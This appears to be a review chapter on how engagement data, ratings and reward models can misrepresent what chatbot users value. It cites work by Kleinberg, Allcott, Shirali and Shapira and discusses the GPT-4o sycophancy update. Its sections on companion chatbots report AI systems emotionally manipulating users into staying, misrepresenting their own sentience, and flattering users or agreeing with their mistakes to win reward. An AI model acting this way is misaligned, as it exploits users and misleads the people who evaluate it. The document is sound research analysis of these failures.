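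Visits can also get longer because the content holds system 2's interest for longer. If p is 0 and q rises to about 0.93, the expected length is again 14 items, but the expected utility is 7 instead of 1. The average length of a visit can't distinguish these two products.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because what grabs people may also be worth more to them. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Expected utility is then 5 when p is 0, 6 when p is 0.5, and 4.2 when p is 0.8, so making the content more gripping helps the user up to a point and then harms her.

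Engagement can also mislead when users are not acting on impulse. If a chatbot settles a tax question in five replies worth 3 each, the utility is 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. If it spreads the help over ten replies worth 1.5 each, the chat is twice as long, but the utility falls to 10 × (1.5 − 1) = 5. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish, or it holds her interest for longer while giving her less per item. So engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

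Surveys can help a developer find out which case applies, but only if they show whether the changes that lengthen visits also make people more satisfied, which is one of the comparisons Kleinberg and colleagues recommend. In the example where p is 0.8, the formulas imply an average utility of about 8.5 for visits of 40 items and about −0.3 for visits of ten, so a survey after each visit would suggest that long visits are good for users. Yet removing the moreishness would shorten the average visit from 14 items to 10 and raise its utility from 1 to 5.

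### Whether system 2 holds the true preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues assume, without trying to prove it, that system 2's preferences are what the person actually wants. This fits the guest who wishes the chips were out of reach, but deliberate plans can also be mistaken. A user who allows herself ten minutes with a chatbot may do so out of guilt, or because she underestimates how much she will enjoy it. If she stays for an hour and has a wonderful time, it isn't obvious that she should have kept to her plan.

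The model answers this question by assumption, because it gives items no value once system 2 has lost interest. Suppose instead that she still gets 0.8 from each extra item because she enjoys it. Each extra item then leaves her worse off by 0.2 instead of 1. With p at 0.8, her expected utility is 4.2 instead of 1, so most of the apparent harm disappears. How much a moreish product harms people therefore depends partly on whether unplanned enjoyment counts as a benefit.

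System 1 resembles "wanting" in that it responds quickly to whatever is in front of a person and can make her continue against her own judgement. But an item may appeal to system 1 because it is pleasant, so system 1 can include "liking" too. System 2's assessment is closer to a considered judgement than to "liking". A user might enjoy flirting with a chatbot but think it a waste of her evening, or value a tax answer that gave her no pleasure.

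"Wanting" also changes with a person's state and can grow with repeated exposure, whereas p stays fixed however much she has used the product. Kleinberg and colleagues say they chose evocative names for the two systems but don't rely on the psychology usually associated with those names. Their model shows how people's behaviour can differ from what they would choose on reflection, which can happen even when "wanting" and "liking" don't diverge.

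### Users who try to steer the algorithm

If the log misrepresents what a user values, she could try to correct it by leaving whenever she gets something she would rather not have. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) works out when this is worthwhile for her. In its model, system 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 determines for how long, and the algorithm selects the item it predicts will produce the most engagement.

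In one of Shirali's examples, an engineer wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges by use. But long conversations earn the company more and suit the students who also use the chatbot. In another example, a therapy chatbot prolongs conversations by affirming everything the user says, even if this delays her progress.

Suppose that a tempting reply is worth r(a) to the user and a better one r(b). If she accepts tempting replies, she will keep getting them. If she refuses one, she gets nothing this time, but the algorithm learns what she prefers and gives her better replies from then on. She values each interaction at γ times the one before it, where γ is less than 1. Refusing pays if γ × r(b) is greater than r(a), which is equivalent to

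1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)).

The left side is roughly how many interactions she takes into account. If the tempting reply is worth 6 and the better one 10, she must look 2.5 interactions ahead. If they are worth 9 and 10, she must look 10 ahead. She therefore needs the most patience when the two replies are close in value, which is also when she loses the least by accepting the tempting one. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead will engage with the tempting reply every time, and nothing will push the algorithm to change.

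This threshold applies when other users' behaviour leads the algorithm to show tempting replies by default. If enough people share her preferences, she can steer it more easily. A button for showing disinterest also helps, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, because she can make her preference known without giving up as many of the tempting replies. If tempting replies hold her twice as long as better ones and the nuisance of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the threshold in the second example falls from ten interactions to six.

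Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of reply is worth to them and that the algorithm interprets their behaviour correctly. The second assumption is doubtful for real chatbots. An engineer who leaves in protest produces the same record as one who leaves because the answer was perfect, so a developer may misinterpret either departure.

### How much use people would give up

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far people's social media use exceeds what they would choose in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their screen time. The experiment covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

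For three weeks, the researchers paid a randomly selected group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. The group used the apps 56 minutes (39%) less a day than the others. After the payments stopped, the group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day for the next three weeks and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. Using the apps less made it easier to keep using them less, which is evidence of habit.

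The researchers also gave a random group the option of setting daily time limits, which in most cases they couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone who preferred to spend that time on Instagram would have no reason to pay for a limit.

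Habit makes the effect of weak self-control larger, since extra use today leads to more use tomorrow. Allcott and colleagues estimate with an economic model that people would use the apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day without self-control problems. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the sample was not representative of American adults. The researchers also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, which probably increased the effect.

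Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of them and more than 100 minutes for 13%, according to *Digital addiction*, a summary for the Hamilton Project (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). Two people with the same screen time could therefore differ greatly in how much of it they would choose.

These figures compare what people did with what they planned, not with what they enjoyed. Paying people to cut back raised a general measure of wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they concentrated better, but had no significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. People can also overuse something they value highly. Allcott and colleagues put the annual cost of self-control problems with social media in the United States at about $20 billion, while estimates of the annual benefit to users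 from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion.

### Ranking by engagement and ranking by preference

If people sometimes use a platform in ways they would not choose, an algorithm that learns from their use may show them things they don't want to see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed and the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown, ranked by predicted engagement such as replying or lingering. Users then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

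Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets to the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The political tweets the algorithm selected also expressed much more anger. Twitter's own experiments had shown that ranking by engagement makes people spend more time on the platform, so at least for politics, the ranking that increased time spent also selected tweets that people said they would rather not see.

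Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, and it contained less anger and less hostility between political groups. But most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated preferences can therefore be partisan even when people have time to think. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger pool might have worked better.

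Asking readers whether they want to see more tweets like this one measures a conscious desire, perhaps mixed with a judgement about what is worth reading. It doesn't measure pleasure. On average, the algorithm's tweets made readers angrier, sadder and more anxious, and also happier.

### Checking and staying

Psychologists at Durham University have compared social media use with wanting and liking more directly. In *A reward and incentive-sensitization perspective on compulsive use of social networking sites*, Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) asked 240 young adults, mostly students, about their urges to use social media and their enjoyment of it. In *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, Wadsley and Ihssen (2022) repeated the comparison with 411 people, following a plan they had registered in advance.

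| Self-reported behaviour | Wanting, 2021 | Liking, 2021 | Wanting, 2022 | Liking, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people check | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| How long they spend | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Signs of problematic use | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The 2021 figures are simple correlations. The 2022 figures measure how strongly wanting and liking each predicted the behaviour after controlling for the other, so only the pattern is comparable. In both studies, wanting predicted checking much better than liking did. For time spent, the second study supports only the claim that both matter. Wadsley and Ihssen conclude that liking matters more, but 0.17 and 0.16 are too close to show that.

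For a chatbot developer, this would suggest that frequent short visits are a better sign of urges than long sessions. But the evidence is weaker than the correlations make it look. One of the statements about wanting was "When I see my phone, I experience a strong desire to check social media", which is close to asking people how often they check. People may also infer their urges from noticing that they are always on their phones. And the questions measure conscious desire rather than incentive salience.

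The second study therefore included a reaction-time test. Participants pressed keys that made a picture of a phone seem to move towards them or away. Moving it towards them took 666 milliseconds on average for a social media logo and 784 for other apps, such as maps or weather. Participants with a stronger tendency to approach the social media logos checked more often, but the tendency explained less than 2% of the differences in how often people checked. It didn't predict time spent or problematic use.

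People may also stay because stopping is unpleasant. In *The psychophysiology of Instagram*, Wadsley and Ihssen measured heart rate and skin conductance and found signs of pleasant arousal during short periods on Instagram and of unpleasant arousal when people had to stop. But in *Prolonged social media use is not fundamentally problematic*, Zsila, Bognár and Shabahang (2026) conclude from a representative study in Hungary that long use isn't necessarily a problem.

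### What keeps people talking to chatbots

Unlike a social media feed, a chatbot can respond when someone tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment in which companion chatbots answered a goodbye with an emotionally manipulative message, such as a hint that the user was about to miss something or pressure to stay. These messages increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times.

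The main reasons were curiosity and anger, and many of the extra messages were short and corrected the chatbot. Curiosity about what one might be missing is at least similar to "wanting", because a cue triggers it and it doesn't require enjoyment. Anger at a chatbot that won't accept a goodbye is neither "wanting" nor "liking". A developer who counted messages would have recorded the extra messages as an improvement in both cases.

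*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations by people who often exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The romance may have kept people talking, or people already absorbed in the conversation may have been more likely to turn to romance. Either way, a system that learned from conversation length alone would tend to favour such messages.

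Users who keep returning over a longer period aren't necessarily benefiting either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters. Of the 439 who completed the follow-up, 108 had stopped using it. More intensive use at the start predicted continued use, but using the service for companionship or confiding in it did not. People who kept using it for companionship reported lower wellbeing later, which was partly associated with having less contact with other people. The study was not an experiment, so growing isolation might have caused the continued use. In either case, these users would count as successes in a retention figure.

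### When engagement is good evidence

Despite these problems, developers have good reasons to use engagement data. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that surveys produce orders of magnitude less data, so a developer who relied on them alone could miss differences that show up in behaviour. Engagement also takes effort to fake. A user can click thumbs-up in a second out of politeness, but she is unlikely to spend an hour a week on a chatbot for months just to be polite.

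Return visits can be better evidence than session length. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 1 can keep someone on the platform, but only system 2 can decide to visit. In the earlier example, time elsewhere is worth 1 per item to the first user and 1.2 to the second. When p is 0.5, both visit and each stays for 11 items on average. When p rises to 0.75, the first user stays for 13 items on average, but the second stops visiting because they expect to lose by it. The average visit is longer, but total use has fallen from 22 items to 13. A developer who also counted visitors would notice that one user had left.

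This reasoning works only if people visit deliberately and know what to expect. Notifications can bring them back without much deliberation. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same point about videos embedded in other sites, which people encounter without having chosen to visit the platform. Expectations seem to be a smaller problem, at least for time spent. Allcott and colleagues' participants underestimated their future use by only about 4%. They also predicted correctly that using the apps less now would reduce their use later. Yet when they knew they would later be paid to cut back, they hardly began to do so beforehand.

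*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that on one content platform, saving items and exploring a topic in depth predicted whether users would stay, while heavy but shallow browsing was often misleading. Users also came back sooner after longer sessions, wherever the researchers set the cutoff for a long session between two and 38 minutes. But enthusiasts probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway, and the study measured success by further engagement. It can therefore help a developer predict retention, but not determine whether retention is good for users.

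Returning to a product is the most convincing evidence that a user values it when she has had time to learn what it did for her and nothing prompted her to come back. Someone who goes back to a tax chatbot a year later, without a reminder, probably knows whether last year's answers were right. Someone who opens a companion app every evening after a notification visits hundreds of times as often, but each visit is much weaker evidence that she values it.

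## What a reward model learns from these signals

Comparisons, ratings and engagement data each reflect several things at once. A reward model trained on any of them reduces those things to one number, which the chatbot then learns to raise.

### Feedback as a weighted sum

Let w be the pull of an answer, in the sense of "wanting". Let l be the pleasure it gives, and j how good it is in a person's considered judgement. Let s stand for artefacts, which are features such as length that influence people's responses without making the answer any better. The score behind people's responses can then be written as

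score = a × w + b × l + c × j + d × s.

The weights a, b, c and d depend on the kind of feedback. If annotators follow an instruction to put correctness first, c will be large. This is a simplification, because people weight the parts differently and the parts influence one another. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, often called a chatbot objective when it took their side.

Suppose a user writes that she is leaving her job to sell candles, and asks what the chatbot thinks. A warm answer congratulates her and asks which scents she will start with. A candid answer says that her expected sales won't cover her rent. The answers are equally long, so s makes no difference. The numbers are illustrative. In comparisons, pull, pleasure and judgement have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the warm answer scores 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.70. In engagement data, the weights are 0.8,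 0.2 and 0.

| Answer | Pull (w) | Pleasure (l) | Judgement (j) | Comparison score | Engagement score | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1.80 | 1.25 |
| Candid | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 0.85 | −0.10 | 0.375 |

The candid answer wins on comparisons, but the warm one wins if the developer averages the two reward models, because the engagement model's scores are further apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the comparison model's gap of 0.15 means that annotators pick the candid answer 54% of the time. The engagement model's gap of 1.9 corresponds to 87% for the warm one. If the engagement model has a share k of the total weight, the candid answer wins only while 0.15 × (1 − k) is greater than 1.9 × k, so a share above about 7% is enough to make the warm answer win.

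The developer can't work backwards from the scores to the parts. Suppose instead that annotators ignored pull and pleasure, and judged the warm answer to be worth 0.70 and the candid one 0.85. They would make the same choices, and the reward model would learn the same scores. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help the developer distinguish the two cases. The model may represent warmth and correctness separately inside its network, but it is trained only to get the total right.

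Training uses only the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so scores can't be compared across prompts. Nie and colleagues, the Meta team behind the AI characters, found that choosing the prompts with the lowest average scores was an unreliable way to find the ones their chatbot handled badly. Long conversations tended to get low scores, so this method over-represented romantic role-play by a factor of four. The team instead chose prompts whose answers varied widely in score.

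### Why behaviour alone can't reveal preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that observing everything a person does, instead of a few clicks, would still not be enough for a developer to separate the parts. They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into actions and includes all her biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and many different pairs produce the same behaviour.

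Take the user who opens a chatbot every evening instead of reading her novel. All of these accounts predict exactly the same log:

| How she chooses | What she prefers |
|---|---|
| She always picks what she prefers | The chatbot |
| She follows cues, even against her preferences | The novel |
| She always picks what she likes least | The novel |
| She opens the chatbot whatever she prefers | Nothing in particular |

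Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the explanation that a person pursues her goals is about as simple as the explanation that she has the opposite goals and always does the worst thing for them, because adding two minus signs to the program for one gives the other. They also conjecture, based on qualitative arguments, that some absurd explanations are simpler than the realistic one. "She opens the chatbot whatever she prefers" would require little more than a record of her behaviour, while a realistic explanation would have to specify how strong each of her biases is and when it applies.

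Choosing the wrong one of these accounts could serve a person badly. Whatever policy an AI system adopts on her behalf, some preferences consistent with her behaviour would make it fall short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post about the result, compares the rival accounts to two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist could use either theory, but a developer who wants to help the user has to know whether she would rather have the chatbot or the novel.

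People do work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because no amount of observation can supply them. Even asking the user directly requires the assumption that her answer reflects what she wants. Under their result, preferences can still be learned, but every method depends on assumptions about how preferences lead to behaviour. The usual assumption in RLHF is that people tend to choose the better answer and that their mistakes are random. Users who follow cues against their preferences would violate this assumption.

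### How optimisation separates things that usually go together

The parts of a mixed signal often rise and fall together, since a clear and correct answer is also pleasant to read and makes people want to continue. A developer might accept the signal for that reason. But training changes which answers the chatbot gives, and this can stop the parts from rising and falling together.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF. If the original chatbot gives answer y with probability π₀(y), the trained one gives it with a probability proportional to

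π₀(y) × e^(β × r(y)),

where r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of optimisation. They prove that training changes the average of any trait g by Cov(g, e^(βr)) ÷ Z. The covariance measures how strongly the trait goes together with high reward among the original chatbot's answers, and Z is the average of e^(βr) over those answers. When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately β × Cov(g, r). With the engagement weights from the candle example, the change in average judgement is therefore about

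β × (0.8 × Cov(j, w) + 0.2 × Cov(j, l)).

Judgement has no separate weight here, so answers improve by that measure only if the better ones also happen to be wanted more or give more pleasure.

Strong optimisation can reverse even a reliable correlation. Suppose that 49% of a chatbot's answers are confused (w = 0, j = 0), 49% are clear and correct (w = 1, j = 2), and 2% are empty flattery (w = 2, j = 0). Pull and judgement are then closely related, with a correlation of 0.86. If the developer rewards pull alone, the formula gives these results:

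| Strength (β) | Confused | Clear | Flattering | Average pull | Average judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 24.9% | 67.6% | 7.5% | 0.83 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 53.5% | 43.8% | 1.41 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14.2% | 85.7% | 1.86 | 0.28 |

At first, training mostly replaces confused answers with clear ones, and quality improves. Later it replaces the clear answers with flattery, which was too rare in the original data to affect the correlation much. A developer who looked only at average pull would see steady progress throughout.

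Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's reply. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-N selection. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score, and less often on the rest.

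The reward scores don't show why answers that agree with the user sometimes rank higher. An annotator may prefer such an answer because it seems kinder to the user, or because she shares the user's misconception and thinks the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues suspect that shared misconceptions matter most when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answers, but they did not test this.

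### What random errors do to a reward model

Annotators also make errors that don't favour any particular kind of answer. Wu tested how such errors affect reward models by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in part of a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 comparisons. Wu trained two kinds of model on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, and tested them on comparisons with unaltered labels.

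The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Swapping 16.3% of the labels halved the margin in the smaller model, while the larger one required 32.6%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, hardly changed at these swap rates.

A short calculation explains the difference. If people prefer an answer with probability p and a share q of the labels is swapped at random, the answer wins in a share p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × q of the data. The table applies this to an answer that people prefer 73% of the time, next to the fall in accuracy that Wu measured in the smaller model:

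| Labels swapped | How often the better answer wins in the data | Score gap that fits | Measured fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 1.00 | – |
| 10% | 68% | 0.78 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 64% | 0.57 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 59% | 0.37 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

As the share of wrong labels grows, the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks steadily, but the better answer still scores higher until half the labels are wrong. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher. A smaller gap isn't necessarily harmful. If every score were exactly half as large, best-of-N selection would still pick the same answers, and in Shapira and colleagues' formula the effect would be the same as halving β.

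In practice, the errors also changed the order of some answers. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% swapped, it reversed 20%. Wu then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, used the models to choose the best answer to each, and scored the choices with a model trained on the original labels. Choosing the best of 64 answers improved this score by 0.335 when the labels were intact. The improvement shrank as more labels were swapped and vanished at 50%.

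The loss of the benefit at 50% is expected, since those labels contain no information about which answer is better. An ordinary accuracy check would also catch this case, because accuracy falls to chance. The more useful finding is that every damaged model scored its own choices higher as the number of candidates grew. This happens with any scoring rule, however bad, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising reward score therefore isn't evidence that the answers are improving.

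Accuracy measured against a single annotator's labels can also fail to show an improvement. Nie and colleagues found that training a reward model on comparisons with unanimous labels raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on test pairs where all three annotators agreed. When they tested it against the label of one randomly chosen annotator per pair, its accuracy stayed at 59.0%.

The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped only the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest margins did much less damage. Wu argues that people are most likely to overlook a swap when the two options are close, but there was little sign of this in the original experiment with photographs.

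Wu swapped all these labels artificially, and the separate study of people who missed swapped choices doesn't give a realistic error rate. Nobody knows whether ordinary annotation reverses anything like 16% of labels on top of the disagreement already in the dataset. Random errors mostly weaken a reward model's preferences, whereas a systematic influence, such as annotators' liking for warmth, gives it a preference the developer didn't intend.

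### Meta's model of "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* reports a systematic influence of this kind. Its reward model predicts whether a user of the Meta AI assistant would give an answer a "love" reaction, which about one answer in a thousand receives. Three versions of the assistant were then trained with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for love, and each was tested on at least a million prompts from real users.

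| Weight on love | Change in love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The love-trained versions were more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and tended to end conversations. One reply to a greeting said it had been nice chatting and wished the user a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every message, especially when prompts were unclear.

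Users often give a heart as a conversation ends, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this association, but a farewell at the start of a conversation doesn't mean the user has enjoyed it. In the weighted sum, the timing of the reaction counts as an artefact.

But farewells probably explain little of the increase in love reactions. The share of answers containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points. Even if each of these answers was twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would raise the total by only about 2%, far less than the actual increase of 28%. Most of the increase presumably came from the more cheerful tone, which users may really have liked.

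Before this training, the reward model's average scores across ten earlier versions of the assistant had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions. Love reactions also increased when the researchers used the reward model in training. But these results don't show that love reactions are a good measure of answer quality. The model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalized justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal.

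### Four biases in user signals

Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2026 about the models they had trained to predict thumbs-ups and whether users would continue a conversation. In a small study, these models ranked successive versions of the chatbot much as the annotators' reward model did. The team nevertheless judged them unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, because a chatbot could exploit four biases:

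| Bias | What happens in the data | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed feedback | Users skip the thumbs after a clarifying question and rate the final answer | To prefer long answers to clarifying questions |
| Ending bias | Users give a thumbs-up at the end, when flattery and good wishes are common | To prefer flattery |
| Uneven ratios | Some uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, get very different shares of positive ratings | To recognise the kind of conversation instead of judging the answer |
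| Confounding context | Users have already shown whether they are satisfied in earlier messages | To score the mood of the conversation instead of the latest answer |

Delayed feedback would penalise a chatbot for asking which country a user pays tax in, even if she was entirely satisfied with the conversation.

The team used these models only to help select training examples, which is safer than using them for reinforcement learning. Selection is limited to existing answers, whereas reinforcement learning keeps pushing the chatbot towards whatever scores highest.

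Signals from annotators can also become unreliable when a chatbot is optimised too hard against them. The twelfth version of the chatbot beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time according to a reward model trained on conversations with real users, but only 43.7% of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. In a test with real users, Nie and colleagues' measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. They concluded that they had optimised too hard, and now aim for win rates of about 60% and no more than 65%. Seven of the eight versions they released did increase engagement, by their own measures. But Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive use illustrates that greater engagement doesn't necessarily mean users are better off.

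A chatbot can develop an unwanted habit during training even if the reward model doesn't reward it. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from answers before scoring them, so using emojis could not increase the reward. Over 120 training steps, the chatbot still went from an average of 0.2 emojis per answer to 0.48, apparently because it copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

### The GPT-4o update and what followed

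OpenAI's withdrawn April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a user signal going wrong. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI believes that the new reward for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The same thing happens to the candid answer in the candle example when the developer adds a second reward model. But OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings may therefore have been one cause among several.

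OpenAI's checks before the release had the same weakness as the new reward. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but OpenAI judged this partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If these ratings favour agreeable answers in training, they will also favour them in a test. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the metrics were good. None of its release checks at the time tested for sycophancy.

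OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, adds that the company has changed how it uses feedback, but doesn't explain how. The company says it cares less about time spent than about whether users did what they came for. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. People could also return out of habit or because of notifications.

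Journalists have described OpenAI's priorities differently. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a New York Times investigation found that the company had optimised the chatbot to increase interaction. The newspaper identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't establish which training signal, if any, was responsible. In October 2026, *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reported that OpenAI was putting more emphasis on having ChatGPT contradict users when they are wrong.

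*WildReward* (2026) describes a reward model trained on users' follow-up messages. Its labelling instructions count "Okay, next question" as neutral and "That's helpful" followed by a related question as positive, so continuing the conversation is not automatically treated as a success. But when a message is unclear, the instructions allow the labeller to raise or lower the rating according to the quality of the chatbot's answer. The same rating can then reflect a user's pleasure in one case and a labeller's considered judgement in another, and the reward model cannot distinguish between them.

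### Whether "wanting" was the cause

In these cases, the reports from Meta and OpenAI support the explanation that the developers trained on mixed signals or on the wrong ones. The stronger claim, that the chatbots learned to exploit "wanting", would require evidence of incentive salience, meaning that cues drew users back more strongly than their expected enjoyment could explain. Neither company reports such evidence.

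The versions of Meta's chatbot trained on love reactions said goodbye early and asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas a chatbot that exploited "wanting" should keep people talking. Users who sent love reactions were probably expressing pleasure, gratitude or politeness. In the GPT-4o case, users may have given agreeable answers a thumbs-up because they enjoyed them, or because being told they were right convinced them that the answers were good. The signal most likely to reflect "wanting" is Meta's prediction of whether users would write again within ten minutes, but people also write again when they are enjoying themselves or still need an answer.

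What a developer should change depends on the cause. If hearts are mostly a polite way to end a conversation, the developer can stop treating them as ratings of the last message. If a chatbot's messages had come to trigger "wanting", the developer would have to correct the ratings and also look at notifications and how months of use had changed people's response to them.

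## Which quantity to train on and how to collect it

A developer can't work out from better data alone what to train a chatbot to increase. That depends on what is good for users and what a chatbot owes them, and philosophers disagree about both. Suppose the chatbot user now spends her evenings showing the chatbot her poems. It calls them brilliant, though they aren't. She enjoys the praise and comes back for more. But when she thinks about it, she disapproves of the praise, because she wants to write well and suspects it is making her lazy. The developer could train the chatbot to keep praising her, or to tell her kindly when a stanza doesn't work.

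### Four possible targets

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Pleasure is an attractive training target because it matters to the person who feels it, whatever others think of its source. Hedonism doesn't automatically favour flattery, because it also counts future pleasure. If criticism would help a user enjoy writing for years, a hedonist would train the chatbot to criticise.

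The main objection to hedonism is that it gives no weight to whether pleasure rests on something true. It implies that if the poet never learns her poems are weak, false praise is as good for her as deserved praise that feels the same. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, and many readers think they would refuse to plug in. A hedonist can reply that these readers are just attached to the life they know. But the poet objects to the praise partly because it is false, and for a hedonist that matters only if it makes her less happy.

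Another target is to give users what they want. People want more than pleasant feelings. The poet, for example, wants her poems to be good, not just to believe that they are. The developer also doesn't have to decide what is good for strangers. But the poet's desires conflict, and a chatbot can create the desires it satisfies. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that preferences adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. A month of praise could leave the poet needing more of it, and the chatbot would then seem to serve her better than before. There is even less reason to train on "wanting" than on conscious desire. If a notification draws her to the chatbot when she neither expects to enjoy it nor thinks it worthwhile, it is hard to see what she gains.

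A developer could instead aim for what users would choose on reflection. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) defines considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, a richer set of options and enough self-control. This target favours honest criticism on the basis of the poet's own standards. But after a year of praise, she might approve of being praised even on reflection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that better information can settle cases in which people learn what they wanted all along, but not cases in which their values really change. If the poet's values had changed, the developer would have to decide whether her earlier or later view counts.

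People sometimes welcome changes to their preferences, so training a chatbot never to cause them wouldn't solve this problem. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) therefore proposes learning which changes users would accept. For example, the poet might like a chatbot to teach her to enjoy criticism, but not to make her depend on praise.

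Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer a fourth target, the standards that suit an AI system's role. They note that annotators mostly apply such standards already when they judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless. For a general-purpose chatbot, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, which admits when it is unsure what someone wants and doesn't pretend that a hard choice has an obvious answer. It puts a person's values ahead of her immediate requests when the two conflict, lets those values change without manipulating them, and respects other people. A good assistant would give the poet an honest opinion if she asked for one, but it could simply encourage her before a public reading.

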